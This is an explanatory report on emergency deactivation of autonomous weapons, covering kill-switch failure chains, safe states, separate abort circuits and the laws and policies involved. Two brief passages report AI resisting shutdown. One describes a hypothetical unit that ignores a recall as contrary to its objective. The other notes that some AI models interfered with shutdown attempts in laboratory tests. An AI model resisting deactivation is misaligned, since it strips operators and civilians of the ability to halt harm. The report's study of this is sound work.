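# Emergency deactivation of autonomous weapons: design problems and the prospects for a common international standard

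## Autonomous weapons and the steps of an emergency stop

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages a target without a human operator intervening. People still build it, decide to use it and switch it on. Its sensors and software then pick out objects that match a description, choose one and attack it. Emergency deactivation is any act or mechanism that ends a released weapon's ability to attack before its mission is complete. The control a person uses to trigger deactivation is popularly called a kill switch.

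States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. They gave the drafting to a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December 2025 draft, describes a combination of weapons and technology "that can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening. The draft includes weapons for which an operator set the target's parameters beforehand and, despite the word "lethal", weapons that only destroy equipment.

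In March 2026, international forums still had no agreed definition of autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 4 September, the experts adopted by consensus a final report containing a revised characterisation. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the last evening, the chair explained that the characterisation depends on what a system "is capable of" doing, not on the purpose its designers had in mind.

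Other bodies use slightly different words. The US Department of Defense's policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons that "select and engage targets" once someone has activated them. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), refers to weapons that "select and apply force to targets". More important for emergency stops, the US definition expressly includes weapons whose operator can override them, so an autonomous weapon fitted with a kill switch still counts as autonomous.

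A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition as long as a distant pilot chooses the target and fires. Stopping an attack then mostly means that the pilot declines to fire. Some guided missiles are closer to autonomous weapons. The US Department of Defense classes "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous because the crew picks the target and uses tactics that make it likely that only that target is in the seeker's view when the seeker switches on. Such a missile may be just as hard to call back as an autonomous weapon. But its crew chose a specific target, whereas someone who releases an autonomous weapon has chosen only a description and an area and, as the ICRC warns, probably does not know what the weapon will strike, or when, or where. Because human judgement about the target ends earlier with an autonomous weapon, an emergency stop has more to correct.

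The United States and the chair of the Geneva talks draw nearly the same line when a commander picks a group of targets. Picking a particular formation of tanks that people have identified counts as a human choice, but specifying only "any tank of this model" does not, because the machine then selects which tanks to attack.

The same weapon can also be semi-autonomous at one time and fully autonomous at another. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2018) pointed out that making a semi-autonomous weapon fully autonomous could be as simple as throwing a software switch. A drone could change this way without looking any different.

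### Four weapons

A loitering munition, such as the Israeli Harpy, is a drone that circles over an area and then dives on a target, destroying itself. People set the loitering time, the area and the category of target in advance, as the World Economic Forum's *Autonomous weapons are already here* (2017) noted. Loitering munitions were then the only offensive weapons known to engage targets autonomously. Some models leave the attack to an operator. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) counted both autonomous and operator-controlled models.

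An air-defence battery combines radar with guns or missiles to shoot down incoming aircraft and missiles. SIPRI's examples include the short-range Phalanx and the long-range Patriot. Crews supervise these systems, which are meant to fire on their own only when an attack comes too fast for people to respond. The crew may sit close by, which makes the battery easier to stop, but stopping it exposes whatever it was protecting.

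An uncrewed boat may stay at sea far longer than a small drone can stay in the air, and may be a long way from whoever launched it. If its motor stops, the hull still floats, possibly with a warhead inside. A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, so a stop order has to take effect in every drone. The analyst Kallenborn asked Breaking Defense how the risk and defensive value of an undersea submarine-hunting drone compare with those of a swarm or an armed ground robot. He thought the answers "very context dependent". How to stop these weapons also depends on context.

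The number of such weapons in use is disputed. The ICRC calls them "already a reality". WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, an NPR report of November 2026, said that humans still remotely controlled the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza. Activists cited in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* claimed that drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few conflicts but had not been widely deployed. Part of the disagreement is over which weapons to count, since supervised air defence is decades old. The rest is hard to settle from outside because public information often does not reveal how much a human did in a given attack, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) cautioned.

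### One stop order, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a crew launches a loitering munition to search a stretch of countryside for military radars for an hour. Twenty minutes in, it starts to track a civilian weather radar beside a town. Stopping it takes six steps: someone must notice the fault, decide to stop the weapon and issue the order, and the weapon must then receive the order, accept it and reach a safe state.

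It is hard for an operator to notice that a munition is tracking the wrong object when its motor and seeker work and its software is running as designed. The US directive requires an interface that gives operators "transparent feedback on system status", but in this case the status is normal. The operator needs to be watching and to see what the munition is tracking.

Someone must then decide whether to stop the weapon. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) considers an operator who has the power to override a weapon but very little time to veto the attack. It adds that the enemy may have an autonomous weapon under no such restraint, which complicates the decision. The paper concludes that armed forces need guidelines on when a human may override. Without them, a junior operator would sensibly ask a superior, and the munition would keep flying in the meantime.

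Issuing the order is the step most people picture when they hear "kill switch". It depends on a working control and an operator who has practised using it and selects the right weapon from several on the screen. The US directive requires clear procedures for deactivating system functions and trained people to follow them.

A stop order travels to the weapon over the command link, which is a radio, satellite or cable connection. The same link may also carry video and status reports back, in which case losing it means the operator also loses sight of what the weapon is doing. Jamming blocks a signal so that a real order does not arrive, for instance by overwhelming it with radio noise. The jammer does not need to understand the order or break any code. Policymakers have long expected links to fail. The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive, since replaced, required semi-autonomous weapons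 aboard uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they would not choose new targets for themselves after losing communications.

A stop order can reach an autonomous weapon and still fail. A designer concerned about spoofing, the sending of false signals that a weapon accepts as genuine, will require the weapon to authenticate the order, which means checking that it comes from someone entitled to give it. Typically the sender attaches a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the key is out of date or the message arrives garbled, the weapon rejects a genuine order. Other signals raise the same difficulty. *A next generation protective emblem*, which proposes an electronic counterpart to the red cross sign that autonomous weapons could recognise, also turns to encryption and authentication because people could misuse the signal.

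Other parts of a weapon's software may prevent even an authentic order from taking effect. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014), a proposed "safety switch protocol" for lethal autonomous weapons, includes a rule under which the weapon registers a new key without letting it override an earlier one. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes a hypothetical unit whose commanders try to recall it as a crisis eases. Its software treats the recall as contrary to its objective to "defend at all costs", and the unit carries on. This example assumes a weapon that weighs orders against goals. A simple munition with a hard-wired cut-off would not have this problem, though it could have all the others.

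The last step is to reach the safe state, the condition the weapon is meant to be in after deactivation, such as disarmed, landed or destroyed. The circling munition may have time to fly off and ditch in a field, but once it has begun its dive it may have only a second or two. A stop that completes after impact has failed, even if every component worked. The US directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operators can end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which is a useful way to state the deadline.

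### How the steps add up

All six steps have to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each works 95% of the time and that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one makes success at another neither more nor less likely:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.74

About one order in four fails, although no single step looks unreliable. For the whole sequence to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to work about 99.1% of the time. The sequence also can't be more reliable than its weakest step. If the order gets through jamming only half the time, the sequence succeeds at most half the time, even if every other step works perfectly.

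The swarm makes this much worse, because each drone must separately receive the order, accept it and reach a safe state. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, a drone completes all three about 86% of the time. When a correct order goes to fifty drones, around seven go on attacking. The chance that all fifty stop is well under 1%, again assuming independence.

In practice, the steps are not independent. This does not necessarily lower the average success rate. If each of six steps works 95% of the time, the whole sequence can work anywhere from 70% of the time, if the failures never coincide, to 95%, if they always do. The problem is that the failures are likely to occur when the stop is needed. The Department of Defense lists communications degradation, cyber-attacks, jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of weapon failure, and several of these also interfere with the emergency stop.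 Jamming that sends a munition astray may also cut the video in which the operator would have spotted the error and then block the order to abort. A 95% success rate measured on a test range without such interference is therefore a poor guide to how reliably a step will work in an emergency.

### Why states want a stop, and why armed forces fear one

The obvious reason to stop an autonomous weapon is malfunction. The US military's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". But a weapon that works as designed may also need stopping because circumstances have changed since launch. The report carried by WGCU notes that under the Geneva Conventions, soldiers who are wounded or surrendering are no longer lawful targets, and it quotes a Red Cross legal adviser who doubts that a machine can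 recognise either condition. *Meaningful human command* (2023) sets out the position, which the ICRC has held for years, that humans should supervise these weapons and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time.

Capture is another reason, since an enemy who picks up a live weapon can study it or use it against its former owner. *Humanitarian Algorithms* includes a self-destruct rule for capture and a separate rule for the end of hostilities. The second rule matters because a crew could launch the uncrewed boat the day before two governments sign a ceasefire, leaving it still out looking for ships. If it then sinks one, the other side has to guess whether anybody ordered the attack. Such unintended escalation is perhaps the best reason for enemies, and not only allies, to care whether each other's weapons have a working emergency stop.

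Armed forces have a serious reason to hesitate over a kill switch, because an enemy who gained control of it could use it to defeat the weapon. An attacker who could send the air-defence battery a valid stop order a minute before his missiles arrived would not need decoys, and the people the battery protects would be left exposed. The US directive does not discuss enemy use of a stop order, but it requires testers to attend to "operational interference by unauthorized parties", which would plainly include a stolen or forged one. The directive also specifies that minimising failure does not mean "never engaging targets", so the aim is a weapon that stops when it should and otherwise fights.

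How much weight this fear deserves depends on the weapon. If a command link already carries orders to change targets, an enemy who could forge a stop order could perhaps forge a more harmful one, so the stop adds little new danger. The objection is stronger for a munition that needs no contact after launch. It has no receiver for an enemy to attack, and adding one only to accept a stop order would create that vulnerability.

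As of late November 2026, no technical deactivation protocol shared by rival states is known to be in force, meaning an agreed signal, key system or response time that weapons on both sides would follow, though two governments could have a secret arrangement. The CCW's existing protocols cover such things as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and A News reported on 24 November that its members had yet to agree on one for autonomous weapons. Their December 2025 draft mentions deactivating weapons "in a timely manner" but gives no technical details. The US directive binds only US forces, and *Humanitarian Algorithms* is a proposal. On 21 November the parties gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument and left open whether it would be binding, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. In September, Russia told a preparatory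 meeting that each state should decide for itself on the specific forms and methods of human control, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

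## What it means to deactivate a weapon

When a loitering munition is tracking a civilian weather radar and its crew wants to stop it, they might want it to leave that radar alone and keep searching, to attack nothing until further notice, or to self-destruct over the nearest empty field. People use "kill switch" for all three, but an engineer can't build the switch without knowing which one the crew wants. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), which covers drones, boats and ground robots, advises designers to identify which functions an abort command can stop.

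### Six acts with one name

Calling off one attack makes the munition drop its current target, climb away still armed, and resume its search. The crew can easily reverse the decision and let it attack. But the munition may select a worse target a minute later, or find the same weather radar on its next pass. Strictly speaking, this isn't emergency deactivation, because the weapon can still attack.

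Suspending all attacks leaves the weapon flying in a holding pattern, perhaps with its sensors still on, but unable to engage anything until someone lifts the suspension. A commander who expects the trouble to pass will like this option because it is easy to reverse, though a mistaken or forged order could reverse it too. The weapon keeps burning fuel in the meantime, so the crew still has to decide where it will come down.

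Disarming the warhead leaves the explosive intact but prevents the fuze from detonating it, for instance by cutting the firing circuit or moving a barrier between the detonator and the main charge. Some designs would let the crew rearm the warhead, while others would prevent this by permanently burning out a part. The weapon's weight, speed and fuel can still kill someone, and whoever finds the explosive can reuse it.

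A weapon ordered to return reaches its safe state when it has landed and someone has secured its warhead. Until then, the crew can reverse the decision. This moves the danger to the people at the landing site. The US Department of Defense gives the example of a drone that fails to release a weapon and has to land with it still live on the rack. The department also advises letting operators set alternative recovery points, because a mission may take a drone too far to return to base. A single-use munition may be unable to land at all.

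Destroying the weapon is permanent, and it leaves falling wreckage and any explosive that didn't go off. The same guide therefore recommends self-destruct methods that leave no unexploded ordnance and do not damage friendly unmanned systems nearby. Treaties define several built-in mechanisms of this kind. A crew would presumably hesitate longer before destroying a more expensive weapon. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Ukraine's mostly remote-controlled sea drones cost close to $250,000 each, while the autonomous speedboats that the US Navy wanted could cost as much as a few million dollars.

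Disabling a whole fleet applies one of the other five acts to every weapon of a type, or every weapon in an area. The safe state and the chance of reversing it depend on which act the order triggers. At this scale, one mistake can remove an entire defence. An outage in August 2025 gave some idea of this danger. *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026) reports that a global failure of SpaceX's Starlink satellite network halted operations for almost an hour and left two dozen US Navy drone boats idle off California, although nobody had ordered them to stop. A few weapons may also miss the order and carry on, so the Department of Defense's guide calls for a way to abort a single member of a group that fails to act on a command sent to all of them.

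The table applies the six acts to the four example weapons. The entries assume ordinary designs, and a particular model could differ.

| Act | Reversible? | Loitering munition | Air-defence battery | Uncrewed boat | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call off one attack | Yes | Searches again, unless its final dive has gone too far | Holds fire on one aircraft; a missile in flight needs its own order | Turns away and continues its patrol | Another drone may attack the same target |
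| Suspend all attacks | Yes | Circles until its fuel runs low | Keeps tracking, but lets real attacks through | Waits at sea, possibly for days, still armed | Drones that miss the order keep attacking |
| Disarm the warhead | Depends on the design | Can still crash into people | Works on missiles; guns need a firing lock | Carries intact explosive that others could salvage | Some drones may stay live, and from the ground all look alike |
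| Send home | Until it arrives | May be unable to land | Does not apply, as the crew is usually nearby | Faces a long passage among other ships | Many armed drones converge on one site |
| Destroy | No | Drops fragments on whatever lies below | Makes sense for missiles in flight, hardly for the battery | Loses an expensive vessel and may leave a wreck | One explosion may damage neighbouring drones |
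| Disable the fleet | Depends on the act used | Many munitions may come down at once | Exposes a whole region | Leaves many hulls adrift | Needs every drone to comply |

The US Department of Defense defines "safe state" in two ways in the same guide. In the main text, it means a state that "poses an acceptable level of risk" given what the system is doing and where. By this definition, an armed weapon engaging a target is in a safe state, "except to the enemy". The glossary's definition is much stricter and requires that the system be unable to harm people or anything else. A munition circling with its attacks suspended might meet the first definition, but hardly anything still in the air could meet the second. The first is more practical for engineers, but for an emergency stop it needs the added condition that the weapon can no longer attack. Someone must also decide whose risk counts and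 how much is acceptable.

People near the weapon need to know whether it has reached this state. The guide advises treating an unmanned system as unsafe until someone has verified otherwise, especially after it has been out of sight or out of contact. Reuters described a US Navy test in 2025 in which an autonomous boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized, and its captain went into the water but was rescued.

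### The emergency stop in a factory

Factories have had emergency stops for decades, usually as a red button on a yellow background. *Safety of machinery* (2015), the third edition of standard 13850 from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets out the design principles. It defines an emergency stop as a function that a single human action triggers to avert or reduce a hazard. The function must be available at all times and override the machine's other functions without impairing protective ones such as fire suppression. Once someone has pressed the button, the machine must stay stopped until a person resets it by hand, and the reset itself must not restart the machine.

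The stop must also create no additional hazards, and a person deciding whether to press the button should not have to consider the consequences. Both requirements are very important for weapons. ISO also excludes machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

A companion standard, IEC 60204-1 from the International Electrotechnical Commission, sorts stops into three categories. The robot-arm manufacturer Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* gives a compact version:

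- Category 0 removes power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then removes power.
- Category 2 brings it to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

If a robot arm is swinging a heavy part towards a worker, a category 0 stop cuts the power immediately and relies on brakes or friction to stop the arm. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* calls this an uncontrolled stop. A category 1 stop uses the motors to slow the arm before cutting the power, which may take slightly longer but puts less strain on the load. A category 2 stop leaves the motors powered so that the arm can start moving again. The first edition of ISO's standard *Safety of machinery* (1996) accepted only categories 0 and 1 as emergency stops, both of which end with the power off.

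Power off is usually the right end state in a factory, because a motor without power can't start moving again by itself and the machine stays where it is. But both editions note that some auxiliary equipment may have to keep running through an emergency stop, such as magnetic chucks, which grip a piece of metal while a machine works on it. If an electromagnetic chuck loses current, the piece may fly across the room. An aircraft is more like the chuck than the arm, because it needs power to stay in the air.

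The categories still help if the designer treats flying and firing as separate functions. An emergency stop could cut power to the firing circuit at once, as in category 0, while the engine and flight controls keep working long enough to reach a field and land, as in category 1. The US Department of Defense already recommends isolating a vehicle's power supply from the circuits that set off its weapons until someone intends to fire. ISO ruled out category 2 for emergency stops in 1996. It would correspond to circling with attacks suspended, which may well be the best state available to an aircraft for the next ten minutes.

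ISO's rule that nobody should have to think about the consequences before pressing the button is harder to apply to weapons, because the operator of a munition needs to know whether it is over the sea or over a school. A designer could address this by preparing a response for each situation in advance. The guide describes preset safe states that depend on factors such as location and battle damage, and it allows for a vehicle that moves to a safe zone or crashes in one. The operator then presses one button and the weapon selects the response. This requires the weapon to determine its location accurately, but bad navigation may be the reason for the emergency.

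### A missile, a town and a shipping lane

Suppose an air-defence crew has fired at what looked like an incoming missile and realises, three seconds before impact, that it is an airliner. Disarming the warhead isn't enough. An interceptor that weighs 100 kilograms and travels at 1,000 metres per second carries an energy of motion of

½ × 100 × 1,000² = 50 million joules,

roughly what 12 kilograms of TNT release. The interceptor also has to miss. If it can accelerate sideways at 200 metres per second squared, about twenty times the acceleration of gravity, it moves ½ × 200 × t² metres off course in t seconds. That comes to 900 metres in three seconds but only 25 metres in half a second, and a large airliner measures around 60 metres from wingtip to wingtip. These are round numbers for illustration. At some point before impact, though, none of the six acts can save the airliner.

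Stopping an interceptor may leave the people below worse off if its target really was a missile, even when the stop works as intended. ISO's exemption for machines where a stop would not reduce the risk fits this case fairly well. But it would be a poor reason to build interceptors without a stop, since the crew can't know in advance whether a target will really be a missile.

Cutting the power is close to the worst way to deactivate a drone over a town. Ignoring air resistance, an object dropped from 1,000 metres hits the ground after about 14 seconds at 140 metres per second, or 500 kilometres an hour. If the drone was flying at 50 metres per second when it lost power, it lands about 700 metres further on. A drone with wings might glide much further, in an uncontrolled direction. Destroying the drone in the air spreads the wreckage over a wider area. It is better to disable the warhead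 immediately and keep the engine running until the drone has left the town, provided that its navigation still works and it has enough fuel. If the navigation has failed, the crew may have to choose between bringing the drone down now, at a place they can roughly predict, and letting it fall later somewhere unknown.

An autonomous boat that has shut down its engine and disarmed its warhead meets the definition of deactivation because it can no longer attack, but it stays afloat as a low, drifting object that other vessels have to avoid. During a US Navy test off California in July 2025, an autonomous boat stalled unexpectedly. Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision that followed, reported that while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second autonomous boat ran into the first one's starboard side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. The Maritime Executive's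 *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the first boat as immobile and adrift and the second as approaching at high speed.

A person with direct knowledge of the matter blamed software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. Reuters did not report that the first boat had stopped because of a fail-safe, which automatically puts a system into a safe state, so the collision does not prove that a fail-safe backfired. It does show that a stationary boat can be dangerous to traffic that fails to avoid it, and a boat stopped on command poses the same danger.

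In a contrasting example from a US Department of Defense guide, a steering cable snapped on an uncrewed craft, and the craft entered its preset safe state, which in practice meant spinning until it ran out of fuel. The guide suggests a remote shut-off switch as an alternative, which would have stopped the craft sooner but left it drifting, much like the boat off California. A better safe state for a boat in a shipping lane would probably keep enough power on to show lights, broadcast its position and, if the steering works, move slowly out of the way.

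### A request to the software or a separate circuit

The cheaper of two ways to build an emergency stop is to route the order through the weapon's main software. The radio receives the order, the computer decodes it, and the program that selects targets cancels the attack. The parts are already on board, and software can follow detailed instructions, such as to spare a particular radar and return along the coast. This method fails if the program has frozen, misreads the order or gives it lower priority than another goal. In laboratory tests, some AI models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down.

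A separate circuit bypasses the main software. In one possible design, a second receiver responds only to the stop order, by opening a switch in the wire that feeds the fuze. The main computer has no connection that would let it close the switch again. The US Department of Defense recommends this sort of abort feature, separate from the AI software, "where appropriate and feasible". It describes the feature as a "back door" past any AI function that would otherwise prevent the operator from ending the mission, and gives a mission abort or "kill" switch as an example.

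A major reason to keep the stop separate is that engineers can test a receiver and a switch under nearly every condition they will meet, which nobody can do for a large program that learns or changes with each update. If the stop is part of that program, every update might break it. The guide makes a similar point about keeping AI functions apart from the rest of the system, so that engineers can verify the rest independently. It also describes a middle course in which a simple, predictable monitor checks the complex program and takes over when the program exceeds set limits. The monitor is still software, but engineers can test it properly, and it can run on its own processor.

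The gain depends on how separate the circuit really is. Suppose that the software stop fails 5% of the time, that the circuit also fails 5% of the time, and that the failures are independent. Both then fail on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of occasions, or one in 400. Now suppose that on 2% of occasions something disables both together, such as a dead battery that they share or jamming on a frequency that both use. The combined failure rate becomes

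0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 2.2%,

about nine times higher. This is why the guide warns that the abort feature may need its own command pathway. A "separate" circuit that takes its orders from the main radio is separate only from some of the trouble.

A second pathway adds weight and cost, which matter much more for some weapons than for others. If the extra receiver, antenna, battery and switch weigh 100 grams and cost $1,000, they add less than half a percent to the price of a $250,000 sea drone, and their weight hardly matters. On a small drone that can lift one kilogram, the same parts would take up a tenth of the payload, and fitting them to a swarm of fifty would cost $50,000. Makers of cheap, disposable drones therefore have the strongest motive to leave out the second pathway, and their customers may well launch the most drones.

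Accidental triggering may be the more serious drawback. If each path wrongly stops the weapon on 1% of missions, two paths do so on about 2%. Factories can accept needless stops because these mostly just delay production. The 1996 edition of ISO's standard even required a machine to stop automatically if the rope that workers pull to stop it broke or came loose. An air-defence battery built on the same principle would stop firing whenever shrapnel cut a wire in its emergency-stop circuit. Its designers will be tempted to make it stop only when it receives a signal through an intact circuit, but then damage to the circuit would disable the emergency stop without warning. Duplicate wiring and self-tests can reduce the problem, but designers still have to decide whether the weapon stops or keeps fighting when any remaining fault occurs.

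Operators can also trigger a stop by accident. To prevent this, the example of a kill switch in the US Department of Defense's guide requires two independent actions in a fixed order, whereas ISO requires only one human action to stop factory machinery. The second action makes stopping the weapon slower. To recover some of that time, the guide suggests putting kill switches in the same place on different systems, so that an operator trained on one can find the switch on another.

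Even a perfect circuit of this kind can perform only a few of the six acts. It can cut the current to a fuze or, if the designers accept the risk of forged orders, set off a destruct charge on an encrypted command. It can't steer a munition away from a town or bring a boat into harbour. A sound design would probably use both methods, with the circuit removing the weapon's ability to fire and the software guiding it down. If the software has failed, the munition comes down wherever its fuel runs out, but its fuze can no longer set off the warhead.

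## What the laws of war and state policies require

Under international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, a crew whose munition is tracking a civilian weather radar must call off the attack. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, provides that an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or has special protection, as a hospital does. The same applies if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

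### Does a duty to stop require a means of stopping?

Article 57 applies to every kind of weapon and does not mention any technical means of stopping one. The argument that it requires such a means anyway has five premises:

1. A party to a conflict must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the attack is unlawful.
2. An attack by an autonomous weapon is still under way while the weapon searches for a target and closes in on it.
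3. Someone may learn during that time that the attack is unlawful.
4. Nobody can cancel or suspend the attack without a technical means of stopping the weapon.
5. A state may not choose weapons that make its legal duties impossible to perform.

If all five hold, every autonomous weapon needs a working emergency stop.

The claim that the attack is still under way after release is disputable, because the protocol's definition of attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary" doesn't specify when one ends. An artillery shell may take a minute to land and its crew can't recall it, yet hardly anyone thinks this makes artillery illegal. A defender of unstoppable munitions could compare releasing one to firing a very slow shell, but the comparison gets weaker the longer the weapon stays out. Little changes in a minute, but in an hour a line of buses can drive into the search area, and an uncrewed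 boat might still be active after the war has ended.

The third premise depends on someone learning that the target is wrong. If a munition sends no video back, its crew may never learn that it has picked the wrong radar, and the duty to cancel never arises. This reading would give armies an incentive not to monitor their munitions. Other parts of Article 57 weigh against this reading because they require attackers to take constant care to spare civilians and to do everything feasible to verify their targets. Still, neither rule clearly requires an army to monitor every munition by video until impact.

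Software in the weapon could also serve as the technical means of stopping, in place of a kill switch, by breaking off the attack when the sensors no longer match the target to its description. This helps only with changes that the sensors can detect, which do not include a ceasefire. Under the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, IHL is binding on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines", so the people who rely on an automatic stop remain answerable for its failures.

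The treaty gives the least support to the last premise, on which the argument depends most. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty to cancel extends only to people with the "authority and practical possibility" to do so. According to the ICRC's 2005 study, customary law (the rules that bind states through their general practice) similarly requires each side to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack. A crew that has lost contact with its munition therefore hasn't broken the rule by failing to stop it.

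This is a good defence for the crew, who can't use a deactivation function that the munition doesn't have, but not necessarily for whoever bought it. Two other provisions cover decisions made before the attack. Article 57(2)(a) requires the people planning an attack to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons, and Article 36 requires states to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances".

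Together, these provisions probably don't require every weapon to have a stop. But a commander with two suitable munitions, only one of which can be recalled, should normally pick that one if it would better protect civilians. The harder a weapon is to stop, the fewer places and times it can lawfully be used. A legal reviewer might approve an unstoppable munition for ten minutes over open sea, for example, but refuse it for an hour near a town. Requiring a stop in every autonomous weapon would take a rule that the protocol doesn't contain, so the wording of more recent texts matters.

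The protocol also doesn't bind every state, since neither the United States nor Turkey has joined it. Some of its rules bind non-members as customary law, but how many is contested. According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript, Turkey said on the last day of the Geneva experts' talks in September 2026 that accepting the word "must" in the experts' text did not mean it recognised settled customary rules.

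### Terminate, disengage, deactivate

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's 2023 policy on autonomous weapons, requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it "will terminate the engagement" or obtain more operator input before continuing. In a military directive, "will" indicates an order, and the weapon carries out this stop by itself.

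For a munition launched on a one-hour mission, this rule takes effect when the hour is up. It doesn't help if, twenty minutes in, the munition is still inside its area but tracking the wrong radar. The crew must then rely on the directive's requirement for clear procedures to deactivate system functions. That requirement covers the operator's controls but sets no numerical standard for how quickly or reliably the weapon must respond.

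The directive also carries over the department's 2020 principle that people should be able to disengage or deactivate AI systems that show unintended behaviour. In October 2021, NATO adopted a similar principle, "governability", as one of six for the military use of AI. Under this principle, AI applications "will allow for" the ability to take steps "such as disengagement or deactivation of systems" when they behave in unintended ways. The words "such as" weaken the principle by making deactivation one possible step among others. A NATO member could argue that it complies if its operators can reload the software or restrict the system to a smaller area.

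The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in February 2023 and more than fifty states have since endorsed, became weaker in the same way. In the February version, states "should design and engineer" their systems so that people can disengage or deactivate them. By November, states "should implement appropriate safeguards", such as an ability to respond, "for example by disengaging or deactivating" the system. Neither version is legally binding. Because deactivation is only an example in the later version, a government can endorse it without promising to build a way to deactivate its systems.

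China made the lack of any way to stop a weapon part of its definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Its working paper of April 2018 listed five basic characteristics of these weapons: lethality, full autonomy throughout the task, "impossibility for termination", indiscriminate effect, and an ability to evolve by learning in ways that exceed human expectations. It defined the third as having no way to terminate the device once it has started. A second Chinese paper, in 2022, used the same five characteristics to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, in contrast to acceptable ones, which humans can suspend at any time.

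China's definition of unacceptable weapons is very narrow, even though it makes China sound stricter than the United States. If a weapon needs all five characteristics to count as unacceptable, adding almost any way to stop it takes it out of the category. A munition isn't strictly impossible to terminate even if its receiver works one time in ten or the enemy can jam the stop signal at will. China's description of acceptable weapons is more demanding, since "at any time" would exclude many munitions in their final dive, but it doesn't set a test that a weapon has to pass.

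| Text | Legal force | Operative words | When the stop applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 57(2)(b) | Binds states that joined | "shall be cancelled or suspended" | The attack is apparently unlawful |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binds US forces | "will terminate the engagement", or obtain operator input | The weapon can't stay within its commander's limits |
| NATO principle (2021) | Political commitment | "will allow for" steps "such as" deactivation | Unintended behaviour |
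| Political Declaration (November 2023) | Political commitment | "should implement appropriate safeguards" | Unintended behaviour |
| Chinese working paper (2018) | National position | "impossibility for termination" | No occasion given |
| Geneva draft (December 2025) | None | "should ensure" | No occasion given |

The occasion for deactivation, shown in the last column, matters as much as the verbs. In NATO's principle and the Political Declaration, that occasion is unintended behaviour. Neither text clearly covers a munition that attacks a real enemy radar an hour after a ceasefire, because the munition is behaving as its makers intended. Article 57 doesn't clearly cover it either, because the radar is still a military target. The Geneva draft is broader, since it calls for weapons that people can deactivate without specifying a reason.

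The US text may soon change. President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 in June 2026, and the Pentagon had not released it by late September, according to IANS, an Indian news agency. Without a published text, it was unclear whether the revision would keep, strengthen or drop the requirements on termination and deactivation.

### The deactivation clause in the Geneva draft

The draft of 18 December 2025 lists deactivation in part III, paragraph 7D, among measures for keeping human judgement and control over a weapon. States "should ensure" that people can deactivate autonomous weapons "in a timely manner and/or" that the weapons have a built-in mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. This wording leaves governments a lot of discretion, including whether to provide for deactivation by people, a built-in mechanism or both. The three "self-" terms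 come from treaty rules on landmines.

"Should" makes the clause a recommendation. The paragraph before it is a little firmer, since context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" to comply with international law. A later paragraph is firmer still, since the listed measures "must be taken into account" when states design, develop and use these weapons. But a ministry can take a measure into account and then reject it. If its engineers left out a second receiver because it would use up a tenth of a small drone's payload, and recorded that reason, they would arguably have met this requirement.

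In September 2026, the chair of the Geneva talks, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented a new draft and explained why the choice of verb was so difficult. He said some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked "watering down existing obligations", according to the machine-made transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

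His remark is also relevant to deactivation. If Article 57 already obliges states to build weapons that they can stop, a clause with "should" makes an existing duty look optional. If it doesn't, the clause recommends something new, and "should" weakens no existing duty. A government that opposes new duties would favour the reading that Article 57 doesn't already require this.

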